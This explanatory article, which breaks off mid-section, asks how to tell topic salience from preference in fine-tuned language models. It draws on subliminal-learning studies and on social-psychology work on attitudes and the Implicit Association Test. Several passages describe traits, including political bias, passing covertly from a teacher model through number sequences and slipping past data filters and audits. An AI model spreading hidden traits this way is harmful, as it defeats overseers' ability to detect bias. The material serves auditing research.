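# Telling topic salience apart from genuine preference in fine-tuned language models

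## The question, and how fine-tuned models come to have traits

A language model is a computer program that continues a text, and developers can change its behaviour by training it further on a modest number of examples. After such training, some models answer "owl" when asked for their favourite animal, though they rarely did before. This answer alone does not establish that the model prefers owls, although researchers usually describe it that way. A person who has just watched a film about owls may also say "owl" when asked to name an animal, without liking owls, and something similar could be true of the model.

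Concept salience is how readily a model produces or represents a concept, whether it favours or disfavours it. A preference is a disposition to favour one thing over another, so it has a direction, or valence. Attitudes also have a valence in the psychologist Russell Fazio's account, which defines an attitude as an association in memory between an object and a summary evaluation of it. A preference for owls should therefore make a model more likely to answer "owl" when asked what it likes and less likely to when asked what it dislikes, whereas salience makes "owl" more likely in both cases.

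### Three explanations for one answer

Habit is another possible explanation, besides preference and salience. Training may have taught the model to put "owl" after questions of a certain form, much as a schoolchild can recite the right reply to a textbook question in French without understanding either. The model would then have learned something about a type of question but almost nothing about owls. The three explanations predict different behavior when the question changes.

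| Explanation | "What is your least favourite animal?" | A choice between owl and eagle | An unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | "Owl" stays rare or becomes rarer | Owl when the question is which is better, eagle when it is which is worse | No owls, unless the task leaves room for taste |
| Concept salience | "Owl" becomes more common here too | Little lean towards owl, and the same lean for "better" and "worse" | Owls turn up unasked, in stories or examples |
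| Answering habit | Depends on how closely the wording resembles the practised question | Little or no lean, if the format is new | No change |

If a model almost never named owls as its least favourite animal before training, a new preference for owls can hardly lower that rate. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), an unaltered model that was asked which animal it hates named a cat in 0% of its answers. In such cases the negative question can only reveal a rise, which salience predicts and preference does not.

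Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) saw a rise of this kind in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They were shifting a model's behaviour with a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). When they added too much of the vector, the model named the animal whatever they asked, including "What's your least favorite animal?" They then added negative questions to their test set and reported only settings at which the model named the animal in fewer than 10% of its answers to those questions.

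A choice between named options should remove much of a salient concept's advantage, because the question already contains both names and the model does not have to come up with "owl" unaided. Some advantage may remain, so the question has to be asked in both directions. The format can also introduce other confounds. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model picks one of six animal pictures. The experimenters balanced each animal's position across the six slots and separately checked that the model could identify the target animal by name, since a difference in recognition could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in liking.

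For the unrelated task, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, wrote twenty sentence openings such as "The capital of France is" and "Twelve times three is", and measured how probable the trained animal was as the next word. Training had a much stronger effect on openings about favourite animals. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model outputs "dog" everywhere. It is weaker evidence against salience in general, because "The capital of France is" has one obvious continuation, and a concept could become much more salient without displacing "Paris". Asking the model to write a short story would be a harder test.

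The explanations can also be true together. The same training could give a model a weak preference for owls, a strong tendency to mention them and a fixed way of answering one-word questions.

### Training, prompts and probabilities

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. To write an answer, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same model may therefore answer "owl" once and "dolphin" the next time it is given the same question.

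One way to measure a trait is to count. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes a typical procedure: fifty questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word", 200 sampled answers to each, and an average over the questions. The alternative is to read the probability of "owl" straight from the model, which picks up changes too small to appear in a sample. Researchers then usually report the log-probability gain:

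gain = log P("owl" | question) after training − log P("owl" | question) before training

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7, and a gain of two nats by about 7.4. In the study by Amjith and colleagues, one group of students gained an average of 3.87 nats for the trained answer, or a factor of roughly 48. How noticeable this is depends on the starting probability, since the same factor takes an answer from 1% to 48%, or from 0.01% to about 0.5%.

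Gains therefore need careful reading. Zhao and Zhong (2026) average them over ten questions in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, and warn that they measure amplification relative to the original model and do not directly measure absolute preferences. In an extreme case from *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), one model named Trump in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for a comparison model without the trait, a difference of about 7.2 nats. If the comparison model had started at 30%, the same final rate would have meant a difference of less than one nat.

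Developers commonly give a model a trait through a system prompt or through fine-tuning. A system prompt is an instruction that developers place before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. It doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends when the developers remove it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on example texts that the developers supply. An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make those texts more probable, and the change stays in the model.

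Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so most of these experiments use low-rank adapters, or LoRA. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA, up to a scaling factor. Training changes only B and A. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The low rank also limits what the model can learn, because the adapter can change each matrix in only a few directions.

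### How a student acquires a trait from numbers

The direct way to fine-tune a trait into a model is to train it on sentences that express the trait. Tang and colleagues did this with fifty openings like "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the chosen animal. This is close to drilling an answer, so the model may have learned only a habit. To check, they scored it on fifty openings with different wording, such as "The one animal I truly love is the". Success on these shows that the model has learned more than the exact sentences, though every new opening they list is still a prompt to name a favourite.

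Fine-tuned models can also acquire traits through subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that does not mention it. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, and most of the evidence on salience and preference in fine-tuned models comes from studying it. In the standard procedure, described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), researchers bias a teacher, collect its responses to unrelated requests, fine-tune a student on them, and question the student about the trait.

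Researchers usually create the teacher with a system prompt. Blank and colleagues' cat prompt begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." It also describes cats as the teacher's favourite animal and includes an instruction to let that love influence every answer. This wording mixes preference with topic salience, since it tells the teacher both to love cats and to think about them constantly.

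The experimenters then send the teacher requests unrelated to animals. In a typical one, they show it a few numbers, such as 37, 24, 71 and 51, and ask for exactly ten more. They repeat this thousands of times with different numbers.

Amjith and colleagues then filter the replies, discarding any that contain anything other than numbers. Blank and colleagues add a second stage, in which another language model looks for numbers with a hidden link to cats. Its instructions mention 9 for a cat's nine lives, 24 for whiskers, and the sequence 99 97 116, which are the character codes for the letters of "cat". The remaining sequences look like noise. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell a biased teacher's sequences from an unbiased one's, it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance.

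The student starts as a copy of the teacher's underlying model, without the system prompt. The experimenters fine-tune it on the surviving number sequences, often 10,000 of them. They train a control student in the same way on numbers from a teacher without any bias, so that they can subtract the effect of training on numbers alone. Then they ask both students for their favourite animal. In the cat experiments of Blank and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the share of answers naming a cat rose from 2.0% in the original model to 67.7% in the students, averaged over six training runs.

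Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one of three model families, and in Qwen the students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Transfer is much stronger when teacher and student start from the same model. Blank and colleagues saw no transfer to Qwen models of other sizes. Tang and colleagues did find transfer between models with different initial weights and different training data, but much of it was slight. Among the small Pythia students that beat every control, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both initial weights and the order of their training data.

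Researchers still dispute how numbers can carry a trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the training data with random draws that kept only the teacher's number frequencies, and the Pythia students still showed 40 to 92% of the original effect. In another family of models, OLMo, the figure was 5 to 36%. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the weights that teacher and student share and found that the transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. They take this as evidence that accidental connections in the weights account for much of the transfer. On either finding, a person reading the training data would see no arguments for owls or praise of them, and so could not tell whether the student had picked up a preference for owls or only a tendency to bring them up.

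Amjith and colleagues point out that earlier studies of preference transfer used teachers that favour the trait. If the student of an owl-loving teacher answers "owl", this design cannot show whether the student acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept. Amjith and colleagues therefore added teachers that think about owls without a preference and teachers that hate them.

The lack of animals in the data does not by itself rule out habit, because training on numbers can disturb the way a student answers. Van der Weijden and colleagues had a separate model sort the students' replies. Among Qwen's animal students, valid one-word answers fell from about 99% to about 50%. Most of the other replies neither named an animal cleanly nor refused, and some showed the trait in another form. A change in liking alone would not produce this. With politicians, by contrast, the students refused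 fewer questions than the original model, which refused 20 to 25%. Fewer refusals can therefore explain part of a rise in naming, but a jump from 0.06% to 78% is far too large to be explained by that alone.

### Why auditors need the distinction

An auditor examines a model for traits that its developers did not intend. If the trait is a salient topic, the worry is that the model will raise it where it does not belong. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case in OpenAI's own products. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. A reward signal in that training had favoured metaphors with creatures, and the habit had spread to conversations that did not use the personality. OpenAI removed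 the reward signal, filtered texts with creature words out of the training data, and added an instruction against mentioning goblins for a later model whose training had begun too early to benefit from these changes.

Those remedies suit a model that uses a word too often, because counting the word shows how bad the problem is and whether the remedy has worked. But according to Hu and colleagues, subliminal learning can also transmit more worrying traits, such as a shifted sentiment towards a political figure. A model that favours a politician could summarise the news more kindly or rank a policy higher without naming the politician more often. A word count would miss this, and so would a filter on the training data if the model had picked up the trait from numbers. The auditor would have to give the model choices, in both directions, and developers would have to trace and replace the data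 that came from the biased teacher.

An auditor who mistakes salience for preference may report a political bias in a model that only mentions one politician too often. If the model is biased but the auditor treats the bias as salience, they may suppress the politician's name and leave the bias in place.

Some auditing tools identify a topic much more readily than whether the model likes or dislikes it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. For a student trained on a cat-loving teacher's numbers, the difference translated into tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", which would also fit a model that hates cats. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed this trace. Hu and colleagues instead search for the system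 prompt that best explains the training data. In 18 of 20 attempts the recovered prompt named the right animal, and one prompt included the phrase "a profound love for cats". That phrase does express a preference, but the score counted only the animal's name, and all the teachers in that test loved their animals.

"Preference" here means a pattern of behaviour. Hadley and Gultepe define a preference for an animal as the proportion of answers that contain it, which is easy to measure but also counts salience and habit as preference. Requiring the model's choice to reverse when the question is reversed makes the definition stricter. Under this definition, a model prefers owls to eagles if it picks owls when asked which it likes more and eagles when asked which it likes less. This behaviour doesn't show whether the model feels anything towards owls.

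## How social psychology separates what comes to mind from what is liked

Social psychologists have long faced the same problem. When a researcher asks people to name something they like, they can name only what comes to mind, and that depends on more than their tastes. Since 1982, Russell Fazio and his colleagues have developed a theory of attitudes that distinguishes what comes to mind from what people like. They have also designed experiments that vary how often people evaluate a thing while holding constant how often they see it.

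### Attitudes as associations of varying strength

In Fazio's theory, the object of an attitude can be a thing, a person, a brand or an abstract idea. The object is linked to a summary evaluation, which may rest on beliefs, feelings, past behaviour or a mixture of these. *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength* (Fazio, 2007) describes this link as ordinary knowledge. People can connect cockroaches with "yuck" in the same way they connect "bread" with "butter".

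The definition deliberately leaves out behaviour. In 1935 the psychologist Gordon Allport defined an attitude as a state of readiness that directs a person's responses to an object, but in 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed the evidence and concluded that people's reported attitudes had little relation to what they later did. If consistent behaviour is part of the definition, Fazio argues, a person who behaves inconsistently has no attitude, and nobody can ask why attitudes guide behaviour on some occasions and not others. A purely behavioural definition of preference, such as one that requires choices to reverse when the question reverses, lets researchers test for a preference from answers alone, but the preference then can't explain those answers.

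The strength of the link between an object and a person's evaluation of it determines the attitude's accessibility, which is how likely the evaluation is to come to mind when the person encounters the object. A strong attitude comes to mind automatically, even when the person doesn't want it to or is busy with something else. A college basketball fan has strong attitudes to dozens of teams, players and coaches. Someone who never watches the sport may have none, but will still answer if a pollster asks which team they prefer.

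In 1970, the political scientist Philip Converse distinguished attitudes from nonattitudes because people answer survey questions about matters they have never considered. Fazio turned this distinction into a continuum. At one end, a person has no evaluation in memory and must form one on the spot. At the other, an evaluation comes to mind as soon as someone mentions the object.

The two kinds of answer look the same on a questionnaire, but they tend to take different amounts of time. Fazio, Williams and Powell (2000), in *Measuring Associative Strength*, describe a study of the 1984 American presidential election that used this difference. Shoppers at a mall pressed buttons to agree or disagree with recorded statements, including one that Ronald Reagan would make a good president, and the researchers timed their responses. After the election, the researchers phoned them to ask how they had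 voted. Attitudes towards Reagan predicted nearly 80% of the variance in voting among people who had answered quickly, and 44% among those who had answered slowly. Quick responders may also have differed in other ways, such as how closely they followed politics, so this comparison alone does not show that accessibility caused the gap.

The psychologist E. Tory Higgins distinguished chronic accessibility, which lasts, from temporary accessibility, which follows recent use and soon fades. Owls are chronically accessible to an ornithologist after years of work, and temporarily accessible to someone who has just seen a film about them. By analogy, fine-tuning on owls would make the topic chronically accessible to a language model, while a system prompt about owls would make it temporarily accessible.

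### From the category to the example

An object can come to mind easily without any strong evaluation attached. Object accessibility is how readily the object comes to mind, and attitude accessibility is how readily the evaluation follows once it has. Someone who passes the same petrol station every day may think of it at once when asked to name one, yet have no opinion of it. Someone may also love a restaurant but never be able to remember its name.

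Jones and Fazio (2008), in *Consumer Choice Behavior*, use category-exemplar associations, which link a category to its individual members, to explain why some objects come to mind first. These associations run in both directions but can be stronger in one than the other. "U.S. Presidents" makes many people think of George Washington and few think of Rutherford B. Hayes, but a mention of Hayes quickly brings the category to mind. For advertisers, the direction from category to brand matters most when a customer has to choose from memory. For example, a person on a sofa who wants to order a pizza thinks of one or two names and, if the first sounds good and is practical, orders from it without considering others.

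Psychologists who study attitudes mostly care about how an object calls up an evaluation. Jones and Fazio point out that people do not usually encounter an evaluation that then calls up a particular object. "Name a favourite animal" is an unusual request because it supplies a category and an evaluation and leaves the person to find the object. They have to recall some animals before they can compare them, and they cannot name one that doesn't come to mind, however much they would like it if they thought of it. The answer therefore depends on category-exemplar associations as well as on attitudes, and the same applies to "name a favourite pizza place".

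The order in which people list things gives a fair measure of these associations. Fazio and colleagues tested this with 93 undergraduates and 24 product categories, such as toothpaste. For each category they used two brands, one that students in an earlier test had tended to name early and one they had named late or not at all. One group listed the brands they could think of. Another judged as quickly as possible whether a given brand belonged to a category. The rest saw the category name and then a brand name hidden behind dots that gradually disappeared. They should recognise the brand name sooner if the category name had already activated the brand in memory. Students did not report which brands they liked in any of these tasks. The three measures correlated substantially, so the researchers concluded that early naming is a reasonable sign of a strong association.

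Outside the laboratory, the brands people think of first are often the ones they buy. Baker, Hutchinson and colleagues, in *Brand Familiarity and Advertising*, note that this correlation is well known but has at least two possible explanations. Buying a brand makes people more aware of it, because they see it more often than brands they don't buy. Awareness may also lead them to buy it. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change how easily a brand comes to mind and see whether choices change.

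### Changing the choice without changing the evaluation

In *Recall and Consumer Consideration Sets* (1990), the marketing researcher Prakash Nedungadi separated what comes to mind from what is liked in two experiments on choices from memory, in which people have to think of the brands themselves. He manipulated factors that make a brand accessible, then measured which brands people retrieved, considered and chose, and how they evaluated them. Making a brand more accessible could influence choice without changing how people evaluated the brands. The effect could also be indirect, since reminding people of a minor brand in a minor category made them more likely to recall that category's leading brand.

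Nedungadi's explanation is that, in a choice from memory, people pick a brand when they recall it and fail to recall others they might have preferred. Some simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a person knows two pizzerias, Roma and Napoli, and likes Roma better. They recall Roma 60% of the time and Napoli 20% of the time, independently of each other, and they name the better (or the worse) of whatever they recall. They will then name Napoli as their favourite only when they recall Napoli and forget Roma:

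P(Napoli named as favourite) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08

When asked for their least favourite, the person names Napoli whenever they recall it, which is 20% of the time. The table shows what happens if Napoli becomes easier to recall, or if the person instead comes to like it more than Roma.

| | Names Napoli as favourite | Names Napoli as least favourite | Picks Napoli as the better when shown both names |
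|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8% | 20% | Never |
| Recall of Napoli rises to 80%, liking unchanged | 32% | 80% | Never |
| Person now likes Napoli better, recall unchanged | 20% | 8% | Always |

Better recall makes Napoli four times as common in answers to both questions, while a change in liking makes it more common in answers to one and less common in answers to the other. In this example, easier recall increases "favourite" answers more than a real change of preference does. The calculation depends on each pizzeria being equally easy to recall whichever question the person hears. In practice, a question about favourites may bring liked things to mind more readily than a question about dislikes does.

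Posavac, Sanbonmatsu and Fazio tested the same idea with charities in 1997, in experiments that Jones and Fazio summarise. Participants first listed worthwhile charities, along with other lists that disguised the purpose. In a later session, the experimenters unexpectedly asked them to choose a charity to receive a small donation. Participants who chose from a list made choices highly consistent with the attitudes they had reported. Those given a blank sheet of paper made choices less consistent with their attitudes, and the order in which they had listed the charities in the first session predicted their choices better.

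A further study makes it unlikely that people without a list had simply stopped consulting their attitudes. The researchers again gave nobody a list, but some participants had earlier practised identifying several organisations as charities. The practice concerned only whether each organisation was a charity, and it made several charities easy to recall. These participants again chose in line with their attitudes, because they now had several options in mind to compare.

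Listing the options does not remove every effect of salience, however. In a 1989 experiment, Fazio, Powell and Williams first measured how quickly participants could report their attitudes to 100 products. They laid out ten of the products on a table in two rows of five and let each participant choose five. People tended to favour products in the first row, although the experimenters had arranged the products at random. This tendency was weaker among people who had reported their attitudes faster, and their choices also followed their attitudes more closely. A person without a strong preference may therefore pick whatever stands out, even with all the options in view. This is a reason to vary the position of options in any choice test.

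### Equal exposure, different questions

Nedungadi's experiments changed what people recalled without changing their evaluations. Fazio wanted to do roughly the opposite, and strengthen people's attitudes without making the objects more familiar. The obvious method, having people repeatedly express an attitude, also exposes them to the object each time, so any later effect might come from the exposure.

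Exposure to something might even change how much people like it. Kirby (2014), in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, quotes the psychologist Robert Zajonc's well-known 1968 claim that merely encountering something repeatedly is enough to improve a person's attitude towards it. An experimenter who shows one set of objects more often than another may therefore change both how easily those objects come to mind and how much people like them.

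Fazio and his colleagues dealt with this by showing every object equally often and varying the question that came with it. Participants answered an evaluative question about some objects, such as whether the object is good or bad, and a neutral question about the others, such as "Is this object animate or inanimate?" (Jones and Fazio's example). A neutral question still makes people read the word and think about what it means, but gives them no reason to decide whether they like the object.

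To test whether the evaluative practice had worked, they used a priming task, which *On the automatic activation of associated evaluations* (Fazio, 2001) describes in detail. A word such as "cockroach" appears on a screen, followed by an adjective such as "disgusting" or "appealing". The participant presses one key if the adjective is positive and another if it is negative, then repeats the first word aloud, believing it is there only as a memory exercise. If "cockroach" automatically activates a negative evaluation, the participant should respond faster to "disgusting" than to "appealing". A word for something the participant evaluates positively should have the opposite effect.

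This comparison separates valence from salience. If "cockroach" were merely very familiar, it might speed up or slow down all the answers that followed it, but it would not help with "disgusting" more than with "appealing". Only a positive or negative evaluation would do that. Fazio, Sanbonmatsu, Powell and Kardes, who introduced the task in 1986, saw the effect when the adjective appeared 300 milliseconds after the first word but not when it appeared after 1,000 milliseconds. A deliberate strategy should have worked better with more time, so they concluded that the evaluation was automatic.

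The third experiment used objects that nearly everyone rated the same way, as positive or as negative, but that an earlier group had been slow to rate. Participants repeatedly expressed their attitudes to half of these objects. They saw the other half equally often, but only judged whether each name was a one-syllable word. In the priming task that followed, both halves produced a reliable effect, and the effect was significantly larger for the objects whose attitudes participants had rehearsed. Exposure was the same for both halves, so it can't explain the difference. The smaller effect in the control half is unsurprising, because people already evaluated those objects as positive or negative.

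John Bargh, Shelly Chaiken and their colleagues questioned how general this result was, reporting in 1992 that people automatically evaluate even objects toward which they have weak attitudes. Chaiken and Bargh then suggested that the strength of an attitude matters in this task only when people have recently thought about it, as they had in all three original experiments. When they put two days between the first ratings and the priming task, strength no longer made a difference, but the test of whether the delay had changed the pattern was not significant (p = 0.11). Fazio replied with a study in which the speed of people's evaluations predicted the priming effect three months later. The disagreement is partly about Higgins's two kinds of accessibility, that is, whether rehearsal leaves a lasting attitude or only one that is fresh in the mind.

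Fazio also describes an experiment in which exposure without evaluation made attitudes less accessible. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (2007) showed participants words that people evaluate strongly, such as "holiday" and "disease", up to 40 times. Participants only had to read each word aloud as it emerged from behind a block of dots. In a later priming task, these words activated people's attitudes less than control words did, even after 24 hours. The repeated readings had presumably made the words more familiar. If so, object accessibility rose while attitude accessibility fell.

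Another possible objection to the matched design is that evaluative questions may make people look harder at the object than neutral questions do. A photograph experiment by Fazio, Ledbetter and Towles-Schwen (2000) offers a partial check. Some participants repeatedly rated the attractiveness of the people in the photographs, and others estimated their height. Later they judged whether each photograph was the same as one they had seen or had been changed. Both groups were equally fast and accurate on unchanged photographs, which suggests they had learned the originals equally well. But participants who had rehearsed their attitudes were worse at noticing changes, particularly small ones. Apparently a slightly altered face still brought back the old attitude and felt familiar. The check covers only photographs and those two questions, and a different neutral question could hold people's attention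 less well.

Practice at evaluating also makes choices easier. In another set of experiments, participants saw abstract paintings and either reported how much they liked each one or named its main colour. They then chose between pairs of paintings under time pressure. Although both groups had seen the paintings before, those who had practised reporting their liking showed smaller changes in heart activity and skin conductance, which the researchers took as a sign of less effort.

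### Accessible attitudes make objects more noticeable

In 1992 David Roskos-Ewoldsen and Fazio used the same method to study attention. Across four experiments, they found that people notice objects more when they have accessible attitudes towards them, which is why salience and attitude are hard to separate outside the laboratory.

In the first two experiments, participants briefly saw six objects arranged in a circle and then reported which ones they had noticed. They were more likely to report objects for which they had accessible attitudes. The first experiment measured accessibility by how quickly participants could state their attitudes. The second created it by rehearsal. Every object appeared equally often beforehand and only the type of question differed, so greater familiarity with the objects cannot explain the result.

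In the third experiment, participants decided whether a character in the centre of the display was a letter or a number. They had no reason to look at the objects around it, but were still more likely to notice those toward which they had accessible attitudes. In the fourth, participants searched the display for something else, and noticing such objects interfered with the search.

Roskos-Ewoldsen and Fazio argue that this is useful because it helps people spot things they will want to approach or avoid. If so, a strong dislike should attract attention just as a strong liking does. A study by Fazio and Dunton (1997) fits this explanation. They measured people's automatic racial attitudes and, in a separate session, asked them to judge how similar pairs of photographed people were. Participants relied more on race if their automatic reaction to Black faces was either positive or negative,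 and less if they had little reaction. Because this relationship is U-shaped, the amount of attention a participant paid to race does not show whether their reaction was positive or negative.

Evaluation also affects what comes to mind, because attitudes influence how people categorize an object. Yoghurt is both a snack and a dairy product, and a person with lactose intolerance is likely to think of it as a dairy product because that category has an unpleasant meaning for them. Smith, Fazio and Cejka tested this in 1996 by having participants rehearse their attitudes to one of two categories that fitted an object. A week later, the object was still more likely to remind them of that category. Young and Fazio pursue the same question in *Attitude Accessibility as a Determinant of Object Construal and Evaluation*.

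Accessibility may also differ between liking and disliking. Rocklage and Fazio, in *Attitude accessibility as a function of emotionality*, link emotional attitudes to greater accessibility, particularly when the attitude is positive. If so, a concept that comes to mind easily is somewhat more likely to be one the person feels warmly about, but this is a tendency across many attitudes and is weak evidence about any particular one.

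Ease of recall also influences judgement. In an experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, participants asked to recall twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than participants asked to recall six. Twelve examples are harder to find, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that they were not very assertive. Menon and Raghubir (2003) studied whether such effects of experienced ease are automatic. Fazio accepts that people can form attitudes from ease of recall, among many other things. A person could therefore come to prefer a concept that became salient for no good reason.

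Someone may mention owls constantly because they strongly like them, strongly dislike them or are merely familiar with them. Even a documented association between two ideas may not show whether the person's feeling is positive or negative. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (2019) gives an example from research on learning. People who see a stranger together with someone they like usually come to like the stranger, but if they learn that the two are enemies, they come to dislike the stranger. The two people appear together in both cases, and the relationship between them determines the evaluation.

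### Whether people store their attitudes

Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, disputes the assumption made so far that people have attitudes in memory for an experimenter to strengthen or activate. He argues that an attitude is a judgement people form when they need one, from whatever information is accessible at the time. He regards this as an advantage because it lets people respond to their present situation. In his view, researchers do not need to assume that a person has a "true" attitude underneath the effects of context.

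Many people give the same answer about the same thing for years, which is an obvious difficulty for this theory. Schwarz's explanation is that a person asked twice in similar circumstances is likely to think of similar things and so reach a similar judgement. Some information is chronically accessible, meaning that it comes to mind in most situations, and using a piece of information makes it easier to recall next time. The judgement can also stay the same when the information differs, as when someone praises a restaurant for its food one day and its service the next. Opinions should change most when a person has little information or conflicting information.

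Several findings support his view. Context affects even fast, indirect tests such as the priming task, which psychologists had hoped would bypass it. Wittenbrink, Judd and Park (2001) found that the same Black faces produced more negative automatic responses against a picture of an urban street than against the inside of a church. People also automatically evaluate things they have never seen before, for which they cannot have a stored evaluation. And a 1992 review by Krosnick and Abelson concluded that the idea that context has a bigger effect on weak attitudes "has clearly been disconfirmed". If strong attitudes were firmly stored, the order of survey questions should affect them less than weak ones.

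Fazio agrees that people construct some attitudes, because the continuum from nonattitudes to strong attitudes includes people who have nothing in memory and must work something out. He objects to the stronger claim that people construct all, or virtually all, of their attitudes. In the experiments on priming and attention, people's attitudes affected their performance even though the task gave them no reason to evaluate anything. The effects were larger when people had rehearsed an attitude beforehand, as he would expect if rehearsal had left an evaluation in memory.

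He also disagrees about the evidence on context. In a 1981 experiment, Chaiken and Baldwin worded questions about environmental behaviour so that some participants reported many environmentally friendly acts and others few. This affected how participants then described their attitudes to environmentalism, but only among those whose answers to two earlier attitude measures had been inconsistent with each other. Hodges and Wilson (1993) asked people to explain the reasons for an attitude, which often changes the attitude they report next, and found a smaller change among those who had first stated the attitude quickly.

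These results are hard to reconcile with Krosnick and Abelson's conclusion. Part of the conflict may arise because the two sides measure different kinds of strength. Fazio generally uses response time, and the 2000 article on associative strength cites evidence that this tends to be a better measure than asking people how important an issue is to them or how much they know about it. But a difference in measures would not explain why context so easily affects attitudes that people themselves describe as strong.

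Fazio has another explanation for the responses to faces in front of the church and the street. It draws on the psychologist Solomon Asch, who argued in 1948 that when people change their evaluation, they may be judging a different object. For example, a remark in praise of "a little rebellion" has a different meaning coming from Thomas Jefferson than from Lenin. Fazio says that water is a different thing to a thirsty person, and that a man in front of a church may call up a different idea than the same man on a street corner. The stored attitudes to each idea need not have changed. People may also judge new objects by their resemblance to familiar ones. Fazio and Schwarz both cite experiments by Duckworth and colleagues on this point, but interpret them differently. Where the evidence comes from the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task, Fazio questions the test itself.

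Fazio's other two arguments are based on logic. Someone who decides that a new car is good because it is safe and cheap to run must already regard safety and low cost as good. If they had to construct those evaluations too, they would need further evaluations to construct them from, and so on without end, so some learned evaluation must already be in memory. Fazio also asks why a person would work out a conclusion and then lose it. Children first add two and two by counting, and after enough practice they remember the answer. He sees no reason why evaluations should be the only results that people fail to learn.

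The first argument works against a theory in which people never store evaluations, but Schwarz need not hold that theory. He can accept that people remember that safety is good and still say that they work out their opinion of the car each time. The argument from learning is a more serious objection because it applies to the opinion of the car itself. Schwarz and Gerd Bohner had conceded in 2001 that the extreme version is unrealistic, since people can remember that a film was boring after they have forgotten everything else about it. The remaining disagreement is mostly over how often people retrieve an old evaluation and how often they make a new one. Schwarz does not expect an experiment to settle it, and thinks the choice depends on which theory is simpler and more useful.

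Neither theory equates how easily an object comes to mind with how much a person likes it. In Schwarz's theory, however, the effect on liking depends on what has become accessible. If only the word "owl" comes to mind more readily, a person has no reason to judge owls favourably, but if pleasant facts about owls come to mind with it, the judgement will improve. Schwarz treats that judgement as the person's attitude for as long as those facts keep coming to mind.

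In Fazio's theory, an attitude can be a separate label in memory, such as "good" or "bad", but it can equally be a pattern of activity that a network of connections produces because of what it has learned. The second description suits a language model better, since the model computes each answer from its weights and its input text. A model's consistency therefore needs the same scrutiny as a person's. A model that gives the same answer to the same question many times has had the same input each time, which is one of Schwarz's explanations for stable answers. A more informative test would precede the question with unpleasant facts about owls, or with praise of eagles, and check whether the model still prefers owls.

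## The dispute over whether the Implicit Association Test measures liking or salience

The Implicit Association Test is a timed sorting task that psychologists use to measure attitudes without asking people to report them. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced it in 1998 in *Measuring individual differences in implicit cognition*. It soon became more popular than priming tasks such as Fazio's, partly because it gives larger effects and more reliable scores. Since 2001, critics have argued that a person's score depends on which categories stand out to them as well as on what they like.

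### How response times become an attitude score

A participant uses two keys to sort words that appear one at a time on a screen. Some words name flowers or insects, and others are pleasant or unpleasant. After practising each kind of sorting separately, the participant does both at once, with two categories assigned to each key. The table follows the sequence that Nosek and Hansen describe in *The associations in our heads belong to us* for a test of racial attitudes, with flowers and insects replacing the racial categories.

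| Block | Left key | Right key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words | 20 |
| 2 | Flowers | Insects | 20 |
| 3 and 4 | Flowers and pleasant words | Insects and unpleasant words | 20, then 40 |
| 5 | Insects | Flowers | 20 or 40 |
| 6 and 7 | Insects and pleasant words | Flowers and unpleasant words | 20, then 40 |

Most people respond faster in blocks 3 and 4 than in blocks 6 and 7. (Half the participants do the two combined tasks in the opposite order, so practice does not explain this.) Someone who averages 700 milliseconds in the first pair and 900 in the second has an effect of 200 milliseconds. Many researchers now divide the difference by the spread of the person's own response times:

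D = (mean time when flowers share a key with unpleasant words − mean time when flowers share a key with pleasant words) / standard deviation of the response times

Psychologists interpret a positive score as an attitude because they assume that people can sort two categories with the same key more easily when they associate those categories in memory. The score is relative, so a person who loves flowers and doesn't mind insects can get the same result as one who is indifferent to flowers and hates insects.

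The score also depends mostly on the category labels. In 2001 Jan De Houwer had British participants sort famous people as British or foreign. Each group included both admired and hated people. The foreigners, for example, included Albert Einstein and Adolf Hitler. Participants responded faster when "British" shared a key with positive words, regardless of whether the people shown were admired or hated. They probably didn't like a British mass murderer, so the test apparently measured their reaction to the word "British".

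### When two categories stand out

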